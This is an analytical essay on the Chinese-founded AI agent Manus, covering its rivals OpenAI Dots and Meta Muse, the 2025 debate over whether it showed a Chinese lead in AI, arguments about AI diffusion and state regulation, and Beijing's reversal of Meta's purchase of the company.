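Competition was tougher in 2026. Attention shifted to OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator to lead its work on personal agents, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). In China, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance released their own agents. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, and OpenAI answered with Dots on 29 September (Fried, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, 2026). The design of Dots is very close to the one Manus launched with. Each Dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra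 model and has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. This is the sort of competition Mowshowitz and Ball had in mind, from a company that owns the model and can include the agent in an existing subscription. Manus has to pay its supplier's price, though Wang believed that Anthropic was selling Claude at cost, which would make Manus's disadvantage smaller than it looks.

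Manus released version 2.0 and an app called Cue the day before Dots appeared. Cue gives an agent its own phone number and a digital wallet with a budget set by the user. That budget is a reasonable response to the problem that stopped Ball from entering his card details on Amtrak's site.

Investors still backed the company, but they paid less for each dollar of revenue. Meta's price had been at least 20 times recurring revenue, while $4 billion is 8 to 10 times the figure reported for June. Multiples often fall as a company grows, so this is weak evidence that investors feared the labs. The June figure also predates Dots, and it is not yet clear whether Manus can keep its customers against a $20 rival.

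### Why applications lagged

Ball complained more broadly that nobody had done much with existing models. A reader of Hyperdimensional listed things that no widely used tool made easy in 2025, such as ordering a burrito by typing one sentence or turning the last 100 emails into a to-do list. By October 2026, both Muse and Dots could access a user's email and calendar, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026).

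Mowshowitz agreed completely with Ball. He thought applications falling behind models was the worst possible situation, because useful products were the part of AI he wanted more of. He was "largely confused" about how applications had stayed so poor for so long.

Mowshowitz's own argument partly explains why there were so few good products. If developers expect the labs to wipe out anything they build, many will wait, and if the labs are busy with the next model, as Krishnan thought, the products don't get built. But Mowshowitz also believed that America had a "torrent" of startups building wrappers despite the warnings. If so, fear of being wiped out had not stopped people from trying, and he didn't adequately explain why so little of what they made was good.

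## What the episode showed about a Chinese lead in AI

Much of the excitement over Manus came from people taking it as evidence about which country was ahead in AI, and had little to do with booking trains or writing reports.

Tyler Cowen made the claim most prominently, in *The political economy of Manus AI* (2025), on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that early reports were pretty consistent and indicated that Manus was "for real, and ahead of its American counterparts", though he had heard it was still glitchy. The post describes no trial of his own.

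Most of the post is about what would happen if a Chinese agent became reliable before an American one. Cowen thought the United States could not keep it out, since many people in China get around a national firewall to use OpenAI's products and America has no firewall. A state can ban the software from its own computers, as Virginia did with DeepSeek, but people will still run it at home, and the Chinese Communist Party could in principle access their data. But Chinese officials would also come to rely on such agents, which would have learned from information very different from what the party prefers. Cowen suggested that China might "beat" America at AI, but that the party might lose control of the country in the process.

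The NonZero Newsletter argued that because agents are hard to keep out, countries must cooperate to control AI risks that cross borders, or the chance of disaster will grow. This argument does not depend on which country is ahead in AI.

Mowshowitz told his readers to ignore Cowen's opening sentence, which he called a "rather silly way of summarizing the situation". Cowen had published by Sunday 9 March, a day before Mowshowitz replied, so he may have known less about what Manus ran on. New Savanna's *Once again, the Chinese have made AI more interesting* (2025) quoted Cowen that Sunday and paired Manus with DeepSeek, although its writer admitted not following the Manus news.

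Cowen's sentence was defensible if read narrowly. Dean Ball had seen Manus succeed on Amtrak's website where OpenAI's Operator kept failing. Shawn Wang told ChinaTalk that people in his community of AI engineers had run the two side by side and that Manus consistently did better. So Manus may well have been the best agent for acting on websites among those that people outside the labs could compare. That is a lead in only one kind of product, but readers could easily take Cowen's wording to mean much more.

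Mowshowitz tested the claim by imagining that an American startup had made Manus. In that case, he wrote, it would have been "a curiosity, and nothing more". Devin, an American coding agent, is a fairly close real case. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, named it as the one Western agent whose makers had tried a similar publicity campaign. Ball recalled that people marvelled at the first Devin demonstrations, then lost their enthusiasm when they realised it was GPT-4 with prompts and scaffolding. "Curiosity" therefore probably understates the attention an American Manus would have received. But, as Mowshowitz was arguing, few people would have treated it as news about a race between countries.

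### Why DeepSeek was a different case

DeepSeek had trained R1 itself, so R1's results were direct evidence of what a Chinese lab could do. Because Manus owed much of its ability to Claude, its success was partly evidence of how good American models were.

Ball thought the comparison with DeepSeek confused more than it clarified. In Hyperdimensional, he described DeepSeek as a genuine frontier laboratory trying to build AGI. Nearly every AI policy researcher he knew had heard of it before its models went viral, but almost nobody he knew had heard of Manus or its maker, Butterfly Effect. Xiao Hong, Butterfly Effect's chief executive, called it a product company. Fortune noted that the company released no detailed technical papers, code or model weights with the launch. Other developers therefore had much less to study or build on than they had with DeepSeek's R1.

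Mowshowitz's issue of 13 March also covered new tests of DeepSeek's models by METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own. On software tasks, R1 and the earlier V3 did worse than OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.6, and METR put them about six months behind the leading American companies. On six harder research tasks R1 did much worse, and even Claude 3 Opus, an 11-month-old model, beat it. Though a poor agent, R1 did know a lot, and METR confirmed DeepSeek's published results on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

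Mowshowitz did not connect these results to Manus, but they are relevant to Cowen's claim. R1, the Chinese model that had frightened investors in January, was weak at the work Manus was supposed to do. That may help explain why Butterfly Effect used an American model despite the trouble involved, although R1 had been out for only about six weeks and the team must have made most of its choices earlier.

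ChinaTalk's guests disagreed about whether Manus was a second DeepSeek moment. Wang and Ball said it wasn't, though Ball found Manus more interesting in one respect, because R1 had at best matched its American rival and Manus seemed to have beaten Operator. Rohit Krishnan said it was, because R1 had been a DeepSeek moment for researchers and Manus came close to being one for products. His argument still holds after the discovery that Manus ran on Claude, since it didn't depend on who had trained the model.

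### Ball's argument about diffusion

Ball thought Manus mattered as a case of diffusion, the spread of a technology into products and daily use. The models behind it had been good enough for some time, and he knew of no American company that had publicly done as much with them. He wanted to know why an unknown Chinese startup had done it first.

Ball started from the work of Jeffrey Ding, a scholar at George Washington University, who argues that countries grow rich by putting inventions to use across the economy. In the 19th century Europe had the best research universities, and ambitious American scientists went there to train. But America was better at turning the science into products, and it gained at least as much from the new inventions as Europe did. Ball saw the same thing happening with America in Europe's place. Americans did much of the early work on lithium-ion batteries, solar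 panels and electric cars, and China has exploited all of them more fully.

He gave several reasons to expect the same in AI. Chinese companies had put more effort into openly released models, which other firms can adapt. In polls, Chinese consumers were much more excited about AI than Americans were. The Chinese government had also made using AI in industry a major priority.

On the American side, Ball blamed both the AI industry's culture and the law. If investors and engineers expect AGI in a year or two, they have little reason to work hard on products built on today's models. The large labs also have reputations to protect. He told ChinaTalk that if OpenAI had released Operator with no guardrails, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission would have pursued it. Butterfly Effect was unknown and had nothing to lose, and an American whom Manus harmed would probably have to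 sue in Beijing. Ball suspected that Manus was better than its rivals partly because it lacked guardrails.

Ball noted that the chores in the launch video all fall in heavily regulated sectors (employment, property and finance). More than 15 American states were considering laws against algorithmic discrimination, none of which was yet in force. Under those laws, someone who used Manus for such work might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan, and Butterfly Effect would face paperwork and liability of its own. Ball thought that the prospect of these laws, after a decade of investigations and hostile rhetoric, had made American technology companies timid. He could not say how large the effect was, but he thought it implausible that there was none.

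Ball admired "the chutzpah to simply ship", but on ChinaTalk he called an absence of liability a moral failing. He proposed there that companies and their customers agree by contract who pays when an agent does damage.

The argument about Chinese diffusion fits batteries and electric cars better than Manus. China makes both and uses them at home on a huge scale. Manus was an English-language product for foreign customers, and the version with Claude could not legally operate in China. The enthusiasm of Chinese consumers can't explain much about a product most of them couldn't use. If Americans bought it and got more work done, America would get much of the benefit that Ding's theory is about. Ball's evidence supports only the smaller claim that one Chinese team was quicker than its American rivals to make a product out of models available to both.

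There are also simpler explanations for the American delay than fear of state legislation. Wang said that people who built agents had learned to avoid full autonomy. The developers of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, early attempts at general agents, had moved on, while Cursor, a coding assistant with more limited autonomy, was worth $10 billion. That lesson was reasonable when models were weaker, but Wang thought it was becoming less true every month as they improved. Butterfly Effect may have noticed this sooner. Schneider added that Silicon Valley likes to build tools for businesses and programmers, while Chinese companies focus more on consumers.

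### Mowshowitz's reply to Ball

Mowshowitz accepted that an American company releasing something like Manus could get into the kinds of legal trouble Ball described, but he denied that this would stop a startup, "or even substantially slow one down". I think this is his best answer, because Ball explained Butterfly Effect's boldness by saying it had nothing to lose, and two founders in San Francisco have nothing to lose either.

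The American startup Genspark soon had paying customers for a competing agent, so the law evidently had not kept such products off the American market. But Mowshowitz's reply covers only startups and does not rebut Ball's explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic were cautious.

He also rejected the idea that dreams of AGI had distracted Americans from building products, because he saw a great many startups already making wrappers. He expected similar demonstrations soon, and releases from "the sufficiently bold".

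His remark that no sane person would use Manus where it had an edge matters for Ball's thesis as well as for safety, because a technology won't spread far into daily life if people don't trust it to do the job. The company's later revenue shows that many customers came to trust newer versions with some tasks, though not necessarily with those that required their credit card details.

Mowshowitz nevertheless agreed with Ball's broader warning. He thought that regulation and general suspicion of AI could slow its spread in America more than was wise and do a lot of damage. He complained that the country was obstructing useful products while neglecting precautions against catastrophe, which would impose little burden if done well. The two men mainly disagreed about whether Manus was evidence of the problem. Mowshowitz had the stronger argument on that point, but Ball's case against the state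 bills would be about as strong if Manus had never existed.

Mowshowitz conceded only that Manus was perhaps a "(minor) DeepSeek moment", if the hype had led OpenAI to hurry its agent tools. His only evidence was the timing. Even if he was right, this would show only that OpenAI reacts to publicity, which it could do whether or not the product was good.

### Singapore, Meta and Beijing

Manus soon became less clearly Chinese. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in May 2025. Butterfly Effect then closed most of its Chinese operations, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), reincorporating the parent company there let it get round American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

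Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. AI Proem, a newsletter, compared this with a reported offer of about $30 million from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and took the offer as ByteDance's valuation of Manus. But ChinaTalk dates that offer to early 2024, a year before Manus came out, when the company's product was a browser assistant. The gap between the two prices therefore reflects the company's progress after the offer more than ByteDance's judgement.

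China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January 2026, and on 27 April the country's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo it, according to China Money Network. Meta had said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase out the product, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. That month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan by early backers, including Tencent, to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

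On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it would delete data that some of them had generated since the day of Meta's purchase, and it gave them until 23 August to make copies. The original founders stayed in charge (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Mostly Chinese investors, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, put in more than $500 million that October, and the company planned to hire both in China and abroad. Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) treated it as a Chinese competitor once more.

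### What Beijing's order says about the technology

A government would be unlikely to undo a $2 billion sale over something it considered worthless, but it is hard to identify a technical secret that the order could have kept in China. Claude was American, Qwen and the browser software were open to everyone, and Ji had published many of the team's engineering lessons. That left the company's private code, customers and people. China Money Network describes the policy as an effort to stop American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property, and talent was probably the larger part of what the order protected.

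The timing also makes the order weak evidence about Manus's quality. The commerce ministry's review followed Meta's purchase, several months after Manus had moved its staff to Singapore. Officials may have objected to an American buyer, or they may have recognised Manus's value only when they saw the price. In the second case, their opinion of Manus would be based largely on Meta's.

Beijing also had a reason to block the sale that was unrelated to Manus's quality. Butterfly Effect had taken American money, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta within about eight months. If the sale had gone through, other Chinese founders would have been tempted to do the same, and blocking it discourages them. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new outbound investment rules, meant to safeguard China's national interests, took effect on 1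 July. Singapore did not resist. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that a company's home government decides whether it may leave (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026).

China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal rare, but Beijing has since intervened in another large deal. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* reported that in November 2026 Beijing barred Japan's SoftBank from buying the Chinese robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB. That deal involved neither an American buyer nor a Chinese startup, which suggests a wider policy of controlling who owns important technology businesses.

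Meta's offer is better evidence that Manus was worth something, since Meta was spending its own money. But Meta was paying for revenue and staff as well as software, and AI Proem pointed out that the sum was negligible for a company of Meta's size. Neither the price nor the order shows that China was ahead in AI.

The reversal complicates the arguments of March 2025. Cowen had wondered whether agents would erode the party's authority, and a year later the party's government undid the sale of an agent company that had already left the country. He was thinking of a later time, when officials would depend on agents for advice, so this doesn't refute him. Ball had counted government support among China's advantages, but Beijing was a much bigger obstacle for Butterfly Effect than any American state bill. Schneider had expected Chinese agents to run into trouble with American regulators. He also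 quoted an interview in which Xiao said a founder can't control geopolitics and can "only treat it as an input".
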